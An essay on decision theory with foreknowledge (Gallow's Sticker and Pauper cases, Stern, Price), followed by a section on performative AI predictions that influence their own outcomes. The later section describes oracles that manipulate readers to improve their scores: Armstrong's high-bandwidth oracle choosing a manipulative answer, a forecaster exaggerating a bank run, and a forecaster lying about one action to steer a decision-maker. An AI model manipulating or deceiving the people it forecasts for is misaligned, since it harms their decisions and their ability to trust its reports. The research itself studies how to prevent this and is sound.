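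Gallow argues that the case shows Meek and Glymour's diagnosis is wrong. Even if the agent's choice is an intervention, putting the sticker on its own gift is better news and still does not move the toy. He adds a version of his friend test in which the sister chooses, and has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. An onlooker who could see inside her gift would think she was wasting $90, whether it held the toy or the coal. A causalist who accepts the tie in No Difference therefore has no good reason to reject it here. Evidentialists already reject the tie in No Difference, and Sticker gives them no new reason to accept it.

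FDT's verdict on Sticker has to be derived, since its proponents do not seem to have published one. The derivation can go two ways:

1. **Choosing a policy in advance.** Suppose the agent decides beforehand how it would respond to the announcement, and that the oracle can also stay silent. Santa did not model the agent, so the agent has an even chance of the toy under either policy. If its policy is to choose its own gift, it will hear the announcement only if it has the toy. If its policy is to choose its sister's, it will hear the announcement only if it has the coal. The policy affects when an accurate oracle can make the announcement but not what Santa gave, so both policies are worth ½.
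2. **Intervening and then conditioning.** Suppose the agent sets the output of its decision procedure and then conditions on the announcement. These are Hitchcock's steps with the procedure in place of the act. The agent's own gift is worth 1 and its sister's is worth 0.

The first method fits better with FDT's recommendations in other problems. In MacAskill's bomb example, FDT's defenders judge policies by the probabilities that held before anyone read the note. If they conditioned on the note after intervening, they would expect to burn if they took the left box, so they would pay the $100 to avoid it.

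### A bet that is certain to lose

In Foreknown Loss, the agent cannot affect the thing it cares about or the foretold fact. Someone is about to flip a fair coin. The agent may pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 on heads, for a net gain of $100. Before it decides, the oracle announces that the coin will land tails.

If the value of betting depends only on the coin's chances, it is

½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25.

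The announcement does not appear in this calculation, so CDT would recommend the bet to someone who knew it would lose. Gallow agrees that this is terrible advice but blames the way the calculation uses chances. He cites the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser's example of a person who turns down a bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems certainly true, not 50% likely, because betting would not have changed how the coin landed.

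Gallow concludes that when we suppose an agent performs an act, we should hold fixed every fact that is causally independent of the act. The agent knows that the coin will land tails and that betting would not change this, so the bet is worth −$50. The bet has the same value under EDT, so the agent should decline it under both theories.

A weaker principle, Strong Centering, would not be enough. It requires only that if the agent is in fact going to perform an act, then what would happen if it performed the act is what will actually happen. Let c be the agent's credence that it will bet. If it will bet, betting loses $50. If it will not, Strong Centering is silent, and the chances still make betting worth $25. The bet's value is then

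−50c + 25(1 − c) = 25 − 75c,

which is positive whenever c is below one third. An agent that had firmly decided to decline would begin to regard the bet as a good one, even though it knew the coin would land tails.

Spencer's *No Crystal Balls* (2018) rejects the set-up, arguing that crystal balls are impossible. A crystal ball, in Spencer's sense, is anything in the present that carries information about parts of the future that are still undetermined, such as an arrangement of magical tea leaves or a state of a time traveller's brain. As Gallow explains the view, if an agent knew the coin would land tails, the coin would have no chance of landing heads, so the calculation from chances would also give −$50. An attraction of this view is that credences can always follow the present chances, which makes Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence unnecessary.

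But even if nobody can have foreknowledge, people may have to make decisions while believing they have it. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, observes that many people trust psychics and that decision theory is supposed to advise people with mistaken beliefs, including those who think the earth is flat. Spencer could advise a believer who thinks the oracle's announcement shows that the coin is no longer fair. It is harder to see what he could tell a believer who insists that the coin is fair and the oracle is right. Spencer's conclusion also applies only if the future is undetermined. If determinism is true, an oracle could report what will happen without being a crystal ball in this sense.

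### Choosing which coin to flip

The agent has more power in Choosing the Chances. It must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white coin, which lands tails two thirds of the time. Only the black coin comes with a bet, which pays $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The oracle announces that whichever coin the agent flips will land tails.

Let c now be the agent's credence that it will flip the black coin. Gallow calculates the causal value of that flip in two parts.

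1. If the agent is in fact going to flip the black coin, the announcement is about that coin, which will land tails. Flipping it loses $90.
2. If the agent is in fact going to flip the white coin, the announcement is about the white coin. It reveals nothing about how the black one would have landed, so flipping the black one would be worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30.

The value of flipping the black coin is therefore

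−90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c,

and the white coin is worth nothing. CDT recommends the black coin if c is below one quarter and the white coin if it is above. As in *Death in Damascus*, neither act is ratifiable. Suppose the agent considered the two coins equally likely choices before the announcement. Tails is twice as likely from the white coin, so c should fall to one third, provided the announcement has not otherwise influenced the choice. The black coin is then worth −$10 and CDT recommends the white one. But as the agent becomes surer of flipping the white coin, the black one starts to look better.

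EDT values the black coin at −$90 and the white coin at $0, so it recommends the white one. Many people would agree, because they think the coin will land tails whatever they do. Gallow calls this a fatalistic illusion, the reverse of the illusion of control in No Difference. The agent should expect tails whichever coin it chooses, so it has no control over what it is rational to believe about the flip. It mistakes this for having no control over the flip itself. But it does have some control, because it chooses which coin to flip, and the black one would probably land heads.

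Gallow again asks what a better-informed friend would think. The friend sees an agent that flips the black coin lose $90 it could have kept, and an agent that flips the white coin turn down a bet worth $30. In both cases the agent chose the act that did less for it. As in Damascus, he defends these values but not CDT's changes of advice.

The warning against fatalism defeats the argument that the black coin will land tails no matter what, but EDT does not use that argument. EDT needs only the premise that the black coin will land tails if the agent flips it, and the agent is certain of this. The $30 comes from supposing that the agent flips the black coin in a situation where the agent will actually flip the white one. The black coin would then probably land heads, and the oracle's announcement, if still made, would be false. As in Ahmed's bet on the past, CDT gives weight to a win that the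 agent is certain it will never collect. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about whether CDT should do this, and the friend test does not settle the disagreement.

### Armour for someone who will survive

The Pauper's Problem reverses the pattern. A prince is sending a pauper into battle tomorrow. The pauper has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive.

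Gallow assigns a value of 10 to survival and 1 to the savings, so living with the savings is worth 11, living without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. Let c be the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour.

If he is in fact going to buy it, he will survive, and buying is worth 10. If he is not, buying would have exposed him to the armoured risk of death, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The causal value of buying is

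10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c.

If he is in fact not going to buy it, he will survive with his savings, and not buying is worth 11. If he is going to buy it, going without would probably have killed him, so not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. The causal value of not buying is

2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

CDT is indifferent between buying and going without when c is one fifth. It recommends buying when c is higher and going without when c is lower. Both acts are ratifiable, just as both cities were in the case where a fairy godmother had left the cake.

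The announcement should raise the pauper's confidence that he will buy the armour, because most survivors wear it. If he thought beforehand that he was 50% likely to buy, and the announcement does not otherwise sway him, c rises to 0.9. It ends up above one fifth unless he began less than about 3% confident that he would buy. Under CDT, most paupers should therefore buy the armour, though not one who had practically ruled it out.

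EDT assigns a value of 10 to buying and 11 to not buying, because the pauper survives either way and would rather keep his savings. Gallow considers this reasoning, "I'm going to survive whether I buy it or not", another case of fatalism. If the pauper buys the armour, it very likely saves his life. An evidentialist can accept that and still point out that, if the oracle is accurate, every pauper who hears this announcement and doesn't buy armour survives and keeps his savings.

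| Case | First act | Second act | Causal values | Evidential values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Own gift | Sister's gift | t and t | 1 and 0 |
| Foreknown Loss | Bet | Decline | −$50 and $0 | −$50 and $0 |
| Choosing the Chances | Black coin | White coin | $30 − $120c and $0 | −$90 and $0 |
| Pauper's Problem | Buy | Don't buy | 9 + c and 11 − 9c | 10 and 11 |

Hitchcock's rule gives the evidential values in all four cases. In the Pauper's Problem, for example, the rule is to suppose that the pauper goes without armour and then use the announcement to rule out his death, which leaves a value of 11.

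The causal values in the last two rows depend on Strong Centering. Without it, CDT would value the black coin at $30 and recommend it whatever the agent expected to do. It would also value buying armour at 9 and not buying at 2, so it would always recommend buying. Gallow reports that Adam Bales used different imaging functions to get a firm verdict either way in the Pauper's Problem, and concluded that the case is no threat to CDT. Gallow replies that each of those functions violates one of his two constraints, and so gives bad advice in Foreknown Loss or Choosing the Chances.

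### The future medical test

Stern defends the reasoning that Gallow calls fatalistic. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. The agent would enjoy smoking and would hate to get cancer. An oracle reveals that a future medical test will show that the agent's lungs have blackened. Stern thinks the agent should smoke, since it already knows that its lungs will blacken whatever it does.

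Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If the agent smokes, its lungs blacken because it smoked, and it may die of a cancer that it could have avoided. The agent knows that its lungs *will* blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever it does. If it finds itself abstaining, it should begin to suspect that it misremembered the announcement or that the oracle was wrong.

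Deliberation can defeat ordinary knowledge in the same way. Someone who knows he will sleep in and miss an important meeting cannot use this as an excuse for staying in bed, because he would not have known it if he had got up. Similarly, if an oracle announces that an agent will take $1 when it could have $100, Gallow thinks the agent should still take the $100. The agent should lose confidence in the announcement as it acts on its intention to take the larger sum.

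Hitchcock's rule gives the same answer as Stern about the medical test, because once the agent knows the state of its lungs, smoking is no further evidence about cancer. But Stern found that small changes to the story make the rule behave like EDT. His clearest example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, concerns a burglar who will choose one of 1,000 houses at random, break down its door if necessary, and steal everything he can. An infallible crystal ball shows the agent that its own front door will be broken down tomorrow morning. The agent could kick the door down itself, which would hurt its foot but not deter the burglar.

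Suppose only the burglar or a kick could break the door. If the agent does not kick it, the broken door means that the burglar came. If the agent kicks it, the kick explains the damage, and the probability of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000. Hitchcock's rule therefore recommends kicking the door unless the pain is almost as bad as the burglary. But the kick has no effect on which house the burglar picks, so by causal standards it achieves nothing. It is evidence about the burglary only because learning about a common effect makes its possible causes informative about each other. Stern (2024), in *The Chances of Choices*, returns to the problem that treating choices as interventions does not guarantee causal reasoning when an agent has evidence about the effects of its choices.

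Stern proposes treating the foreknown fact as the result of an intervention too. The agent supposes that something independent of both itself and the burglar will break the door. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not the agent kicks the door, so it doesn't kick and avoids hurting its foot. In the medical test, the agent supposes that something other than its own choice will blacken its lungs, so it smokes.

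He does not claim that the agent should *believe* this. His justification is that people deliberating about a choice have to regard it as independent of everything they already have evidence about, an idea he finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Treating the choice as an intervention is enough to secure that independence when the evidence is ordinary, but evidence about the choice's effects requires a second intervention.

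Gallow objects that Stern's rule permits absurd choices. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle announces that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds this fixed while supposing that it takes the $1, it still ends up $100 richer, so the rule permits it to take the $1. Gallow finds this absurd because the agent has complete control over how much it gets, but under the rule it reasons as if it had no control.

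Stern's best case for his rule is an everyday one. Suppose a person's lungs are already black and will stay that way, but the only statistical model available has a single variable for whether a smoker's lungs will blacken. Updating on that variable as if it were an effect of the coming choice would distort the advice. It is right to treat the variable as set from outside, because the person cannot affect it. But when the blackening is only foretold, the agent's lungs are still healthy and the agent may have influence over them, which Stern's rule leaves out.

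Causal decision theorists disagree about his second version of the medical test, which adds a gene that also blackens the lungs but protects against cancer. Stern thinks causal reasoning gives no cancer-related reason to abstain from smoking. Gallow thinks CDT recommends against whichever act the agent expects to perform. An agent that expects to abstain should conclude that it probably has the gene, so smoking would do it little harm. An agent that expects to smoke should conclude that it probably lacks the gene, so smoking is likely to kill it.

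### Price's account of causation

Roberts drew the bolder conclusion from cases like Sticker that placing the sticker causes Santa to have given the agent the toy. According to Gallow, Price agrees. Price's argument begins with a conflict he sees in Lewis's views.

An agent can bet on a fair coin for free. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Given the coin's fair chances, betting on heads has an expected value of $50 and betting on tails $25. But a source with access to the future reveals that when this agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Given that evidence, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50. Lewis thought that credences should follow inadmissible evidence, so he should recommend betting on tails.

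When the agent may also decline to bet, the revelation covers only how the coin tends to land *if* the agent bets. Lewis insisted that CDT use credences that are not conditional on the act, and Price argues that the only such credence available is the 50% chance. An agent following CDT would therefore switch to heads because of an extra option that nobody would take.

A causalist can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the agent a credence b that it will bet. If the coin is fair when the agent does not bet, the agent's overall credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). Tails is then the better bet whenever b is above about 34%, and an agent offered a free bet should be nearly certain to take it. Price could not accept this, because he holds that people have no credences about an act while they are deliberating about it.

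He also describes a version with no such escape. A fair coin tossed at midnight will determine whether an opaque box contains $1,000,000 tomorrow, and the agent may take an extra $1,000 now. A crystal ball shows that the box will contain the million for 99% of those who decline the $1,000 and 1% of those who accept it. CDT recommends accepting, as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends declining.

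Price resolves the conflict by changing the account of causation. Lewis thought that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowledge of it would guide a rational person's credences. Price similarly holds that nothing deserves to be called causation unless knowledge of it would guide a rational person's decisions. On his proposal, B depends causally on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence for or against B. Declining the $1,000 then counts as a cause of the coin landing the right way, so CDT and EDT agree.

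This view has the advantage of explaining why causation should matter to someone making a choice, which causalists usually take for granted. They can reply that calling a correlation "causation" does not give anyone a new power, and that a person who took only one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price denies the second claim because, in his sense of causation, the million would not have been there if the person had taken both. He allows others to keep the ordinary meaning of the word, but thinks they should then admit that CDT gives bad advice in these cases. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) develops the point into a dilemma for causalists.

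The smoking lesion seems to be a counterexample, since abstaining from smoking would not remove a lesion. Price replies that an agent should ignore any correlation that would disappear if someone assigned its act at random. People told at random to abstain would have the lesion as often as people told to smoke. But if a predictor could foresee even random choices, people randomly assigned to take one box would still end up richer than people assigned to take both.

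In Sticker, the result of this test depends on whom it includes. Suppose many people place their stickers at random, and the oracle truthfully tells each of them whether the gift with the sticker will hold the toy or the coal. Half of those who put the sticker on their own gift get the toy, as do half of those who put it on their sibling's. But among the people who hear "toy", everyone with the sticker on their own gift gets the toy and nobody else does. This correlation arises because the announcement sorts people by whether the sticker is on the gift with the toy. Price assesses evidence from the point of view of the deliberating agent, who has heard the announcement, so he has to count the sticker as a cause. A causalist can reply that the full trial is a better test of whether the sticker affects who gets the toy, and that it shows no effect.

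## AI predictions that change what they predict

Unlike the oracles in Gallow's cases, an AI oracle cannot see the future, but its forecast can change what happens. For example, publicly predicting a bank run can help cause one. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative.

### Loss and fixed points

Suppose an AI oracle publishes a number x and an outcome follows. Let Y(x) be the outcome if the oracle publishes x. It is random, with average f(x) and variance v(x). If the oracle's loss is its squared error, its expected loss is

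L(x) = E[(x − Y(x))²] = (x − f(x))² + v(x).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the average outcome it leads to, and the second is the remaining noise. When a forecast has no effect, as with tomorrow's sunrise, f and v are the same for every x, and the oracle does best by reporting the average. When they depend on x, the oracle can also lower its loss by publishing a forecast that makes the outcome less noisy.

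A prediction x is self-confirming, or a fixed point, if f(x) = x, and there may be several such predictions. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true.

Suppose an oracle announces the probability of a single event, and the event has an 80% chance of happening if it announces 80% but a 30% chance if it announces 30%. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first announcement and 0.21 for the second. An oracle that minimises its expected error would therefore announce 80% rather than 30%, even if the event is a war. An oracle whose only goal is to report its beliefs honestly has no reason to choose one over the other.

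### Armstrong's simulation of four oracles

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed ACDT, tested four oracle designs on one artificial problem. At each of 10,000 steps, the oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution whose mean is

f(x) = 2x + 2 for x ≤ −1

f(x) = x + 1 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x ≥ 1.

This curve has fixed points at −2 and 4. The standard deviation is 0 up to x = −2.5, then 1 until x = 1, and equal to x after that, so the expected loss is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Armstrong made an exception for a tiny region around x = 2.5, where the outcome matches the prediction and the loss is zero. This region represents an answer that hacks the set-up or tricks the people reading it.

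The first design, which Armstrong calls the deluded oracle, ignores its own influence. Its first prediction is random, and each later one is the average of the outcomes it has seen so far, which would be sensible if its predictions had no effect. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it ended at x = 4 with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7%, it got stuck at −5, where the average outcome is −8 and the loss is 9. In both groups, its loss was lower while it was learning than after it settled.

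The slope of the curve explains where the oracle's prediction went. Each new outcome pulls the average towards itself, so the prediction tends to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where f(x) is below x. At −2 the slope is 2, so a prediction of −1.9 leads to an average outcome of −1.8, which pulls the next prediction further up, while −2.1 leads to −2.2, which pulls it further down. At 4 the slope is −5/6, so a prediction of 4.1 leads to about 3.91 and one of 3.9 to about 4.08, and the prediction drifts back towards 4 from either side.

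A prediction that starts below −2 falls until it reaches the limit of −5, and without that limit it would fall forever. Starting points below −2 make up 30% of the range, which is close to the share of runs that got stuck.

Armstrong adds that the oracle would not have converged to 4 if the curve had been steeper there. This is true of an oracle that predicts only from the latest outcomes, since its errors would alternate in sign and grow if the slope were below −1. But an oracle that averages its whole history adjusts its predictions by smaller and smaller amounts, so it should still converge to 4 as long as the slope is less than 1.

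The other designs gave different results:

| Design | Final prediction | Average outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its influence (30.7%) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Low bandwidth (50.3%) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Low bandwidth (49.7%) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| High bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, when its answer is hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |

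The low-bandwidth oracle accounts for its influence but can choose only among 11 whole numbers. It spent 1,000 steps trying them and the remaining 9,000 repeating the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 and −3 about equally often. The prediction −2 is right on average but noisy, while −3 is always wrong by exactly 1.

The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way but can choose among 101 values, spaced 0.1 apart. It found a manipulative answer, 2.5, and repeated it for the rest of the run. Restricting the options protected the low-bandwidth oracle only because manipulative answers were rare in this problem and none was a whole number.

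The counterfactual oracle learns only from the steps, on average one in ten, in which the set-up replaces its answer with 0 before anyone sees it. Its prediction settled at 1, the average outcome when the published number is 0. Armstrong reports that its loss fell to zero, but his formula for this design, (x − 1)², omits the outcome's variance of 1. By the measure he uses for the other designs, its loss is 1.

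Its answer also does not describe what happens when people read it. If it publishes 1, the average outcome is 2 and the expected loss is 2. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. Someone who asks what would happen if nobody read the answer, and then reads it, learns about a situation different from their own.

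### What remains when an oracle ignores its influence

Armstrong's first oracle never tried to steer the outcome. It did not choose a prediction of 2.5, which would have given a loss of 0, or −2, which would have given a loss of 1. But its predictions still changed the outcomes, which in turn changed its later predictions. Ignoring its influence removed the oracle's incentive to steer but not this feedback, which led to worse predictions than a deliberate search among a few options would have found.

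This kind of feedback does not require repeated training. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. They equate this with following lonely causal decision theory, a version of CDT in which an agent treats other agents' decisions as unaffected by its own. Such an oracle may still know that the world contains a forecasting system just like itself. To predict the world, it then has to predict that system's forecast, which depends on the system's own model of a similar forecaster, and so on. If the oracle resolves this regress by looking for a self-consistent answer, it ends at a fixed point.

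Hudson and Treutlein think this may be safer than letting an oracle choose the fixed point that suits its score, but they worry that nobody knows which fixed point it will reach. The oracle could instead assume that the other system's answers come from a simple, predetermined forecaster. That would stop the regress, but the oracle would then be describing a slightly different world from the real one.

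People can also make an arbitrary forecast more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made the same Newcomb-style choice five times and learnt after each round whether an AI had predicted it correctly. The AI made the same prediction every time. When it predicted two-boxing, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants changed their behaviour, but when it predicted one-boxing, its accuracy stayed roughly the same. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might think the AI was learning about the participants.

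### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two standards that a prediction x* might meet:

Stable: x* minimises E[(x − Y(x*))²] over all x.

Optimal: x* minimises E[(x − Y(x))²] over all x.

A prediction is stable if, given the outcomes it produces, no other prediction would have a lower loss. A forecaster that ignores its own influence compares predictions this way, holding the outcomes fixed. A prediction is optimal if it has the lowest loss when that influence is included, so that each alternative is judged by the outcomes it would produce.

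In a version of their biased-coin example, the standards favor different forecasts. Announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The only stable forecast is 75%, which exactly matches the true probability it produces. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, which produces a true probability of only 76.7%. This exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, so the forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833 despite an error of nearly 7 percentage points.

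In Armstrong's problem, the predictions 4 and −2 are both stable, and 2.5 is optimal. His limits on what the oracle can predict make −5 stable too, because a prediction of −5 leads to outcomes that average −8, and −5 is the closest the oracle can get. A stable prediction can therefore be badly wrong if the limits prevent the oracle from giving the right answer.

There may also be no stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A forecaster that always retrains on the latest outcome then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. The man in Damascus has a similar problem, because he wants to change his choice as soon as he is sure of it.

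Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) make the connection with ratifiability explicit in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If a CDT oracle believes that its forecast affects its score and is correlated with the outcome but does not cause the outcome, it can ratify only a fixed point. If its causal model includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, it will instead look for the optimal forecast, as an EDT oracle would.

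Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a unique stable prediction if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. For a squared error on a single number, influence is weak enough if, roughly, any change in the forecast changes the outcomes by a smaller amount. Armstrong's curve violates this condition on the left, where the slope is 2. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal predictions lie close together when influence is weak, so a forecaster with little influence would gain little by exploiting it.

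Real responses to predictions are often discontinuous, which violates the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate much more often than those just above it. In such cases a single stable model may not exist, and when predictions strongly influence outcomes, finding one can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

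Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster randomise. They use "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss over time is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the forecaster picks at random from the models such a method has produced, the mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, however people respond to the predictions. One such method is to predict the average of past outcomes. In the example where retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, the average settles near one half, which is also the optimal prediction.

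Armstrong's deluded oracle uses the same method, and his problem fits the theorem apart from a technical condition that losses be bounded. The oracle does reach stable predictions, but with losses of 16 and 9. The guarantee does not rule out such losses because it compares the learner with other predictions on the outcomes that occurred, not on the outcomes those predictions would have caused.

A similar doubt applies to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Perdomo proves there that multicalibrated forecasts, which are correct on average within many overlapping groups of cases, are also stable. This accuracy is useful, but it does not determine which of several possible futures the forecasts will help bring about.

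### Scoring rules for influential forecasts

A scoring rule scores a forecast according to the outcome. A rule is strictly proper if the forecaster can maximise its expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Negative squared error and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome are both strictly proper, and language models are trained on the second. But the usual proofs assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

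*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when a forecast can influence a yes-or-no event, proper scoring rules can reward the forecaster for manipulating that event. Oesterheld and colleagues ask how far the best-scoring forecast will be from an honest one. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made.

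Their example is an AI that publishes the probability p of a bank run. Readers respond so that the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09, and 60% has a loss of 0.24. But a forecaster that announces a run as *certain* makes it 94.6% likely and has a loss of only 0.054. It therefore does best by causing a probable bank run and exaggerating how probable it is.

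Some calculus shows why honesty fails so easily. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). At the best forecast between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response. The error is the forecaster's influence multiplied by the distance of its forecast from one half. It vanishes only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%. In the coin example, the slope is 0.2 and the forecast is one third above one half, which gives the error of nearly 7 percentage points.

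Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the best report is not a fixed point, even though exactly one fixed point exists and the response dampens the forecast's influence. If the response curve is smooth and drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

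One could still hope to make the errors small. For two outcomes, this is possible. Any strictly proper rule comes from a convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score for correctly reporting p. The best report then satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p).

If G is an exponential function, e^(Kp), the last ratio is 1/K at every p. A large K makes the error as small as the designer wants, but it also makes the stakes very uneven. If the slope can be as high as 1 and the designer wants errors of at most 1 percentage point, for example, K is 100. A small misreport near two thirds then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee, and they expect an AI trained with one of these rules to predict poorly wherever the stakes are low.

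For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error bound that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. In a simulation of forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10 across the 948 runs that finished.

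Even if a rule made the forecaster perfectly honest, it would still prefer some honest answers to others. With the exponential rule, G always rises with p, so the forecaster prefers the fixed point at which the event is most likely and would still announce 80% rather than 30%. More generally, a strictly proper rule never makes a fixed point best if it lies between two others, so a bank forecaster restricted to honest answers would choose 10% or 90% but never 60%.

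Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the probabilities. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to fixed points, and which one they reach depends on factors such as where training started. The forecaster no longer selects the fixed point with the best score, but Armstrong's runs show that the starting point can also lead to a bad outcome.

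### Forecasts conditional on the response

Another approach is to ask for forecasts that do not depend on how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers a forecast of Covid-19 cases. In its simplified model, there will be many cases unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does if the forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%. Any single forecast is therefore wrong. But the forecaster can truthfully give two conditional forecasts: many cases without distancing and few with it.

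Including the government's decision in the question works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through that decision. With the decision specified, the forecast has no further effect. If the causal graph contains any other open path from the forecast to the outcome, some models that fit the graph will have no correct forecast.

However, conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation because the forecaster can affect which action people take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a project to succeed and will choose the action with the higher forecast. Action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

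If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If it falsely reports that action 1 has a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes action 2. The forecaster was honest about action 2, which is also easier to predict, so its expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries action 1. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

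Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters tell the lie about action 1. The decision-maker takes action 2, and both score zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the honest forecaster's expected score becomes

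ln 0.5 − (0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.22.

So the shared lie is not an equilibrium. A forecaster also gains nothing by pushing the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that makes prediction easier for its rival too. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. He also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, so designers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

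He tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained with the zero-sum score did not become manipulative. Zero-sum training could also remove manipulation a model had already learnt, and did so fastest when the competitors were two slightly different predictions from the same model.

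The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, though the experiment with differing predictions suggests that forecasters can stay honest despite some disagreement. The listed actions must also be specific enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a forecaster could still influence which dish the professor orders.

Boeken and colleagues offer a remedy that needs only one forecaster. The expected squared error consists of the forecast's inaccuracy, (p − f(p))², and the noise in the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)). A forecaster manipulates people to reduce the noise, so the designer can estimate the noise and subtract it. If n independent outcomes follow the same forecast p and a share m of them are positive, the penalty is

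(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1),

which on average equals the inaccuracy alone. For the self-confirming forecasts of 80% and 30%, the expected penalty is now zero in both cases, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer either. In the bank example, announcing a certain run has an expected penalty of about 0.003, so each of the three honest forecasts is better.

This penalty deals directly with the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues identified, and it avoids their impossibility result because it uses several outcomes instead of one. Its main limitation is that it needs those outcomes, since the formula divides by zero when there is only one. A designer might observe many similar loan applicants who received the same forecast, but would see only one outcome for whether a particular bank has a run next week.

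### Choosing among honest answers

Once a forecaster is indifferent among fixed points, something else must determine which one it reports. Heitzig considers a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, though 80% is unstable. If the oracle picks one of these numbers, it makes a decision about the founder's future that she did not ask it to make. People consult oracles in order to act on the answers, so Heitzig worries less about the oracle's influence than about its freedom to choose which number to report.

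His solution is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule. Write f(C) for the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. The set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

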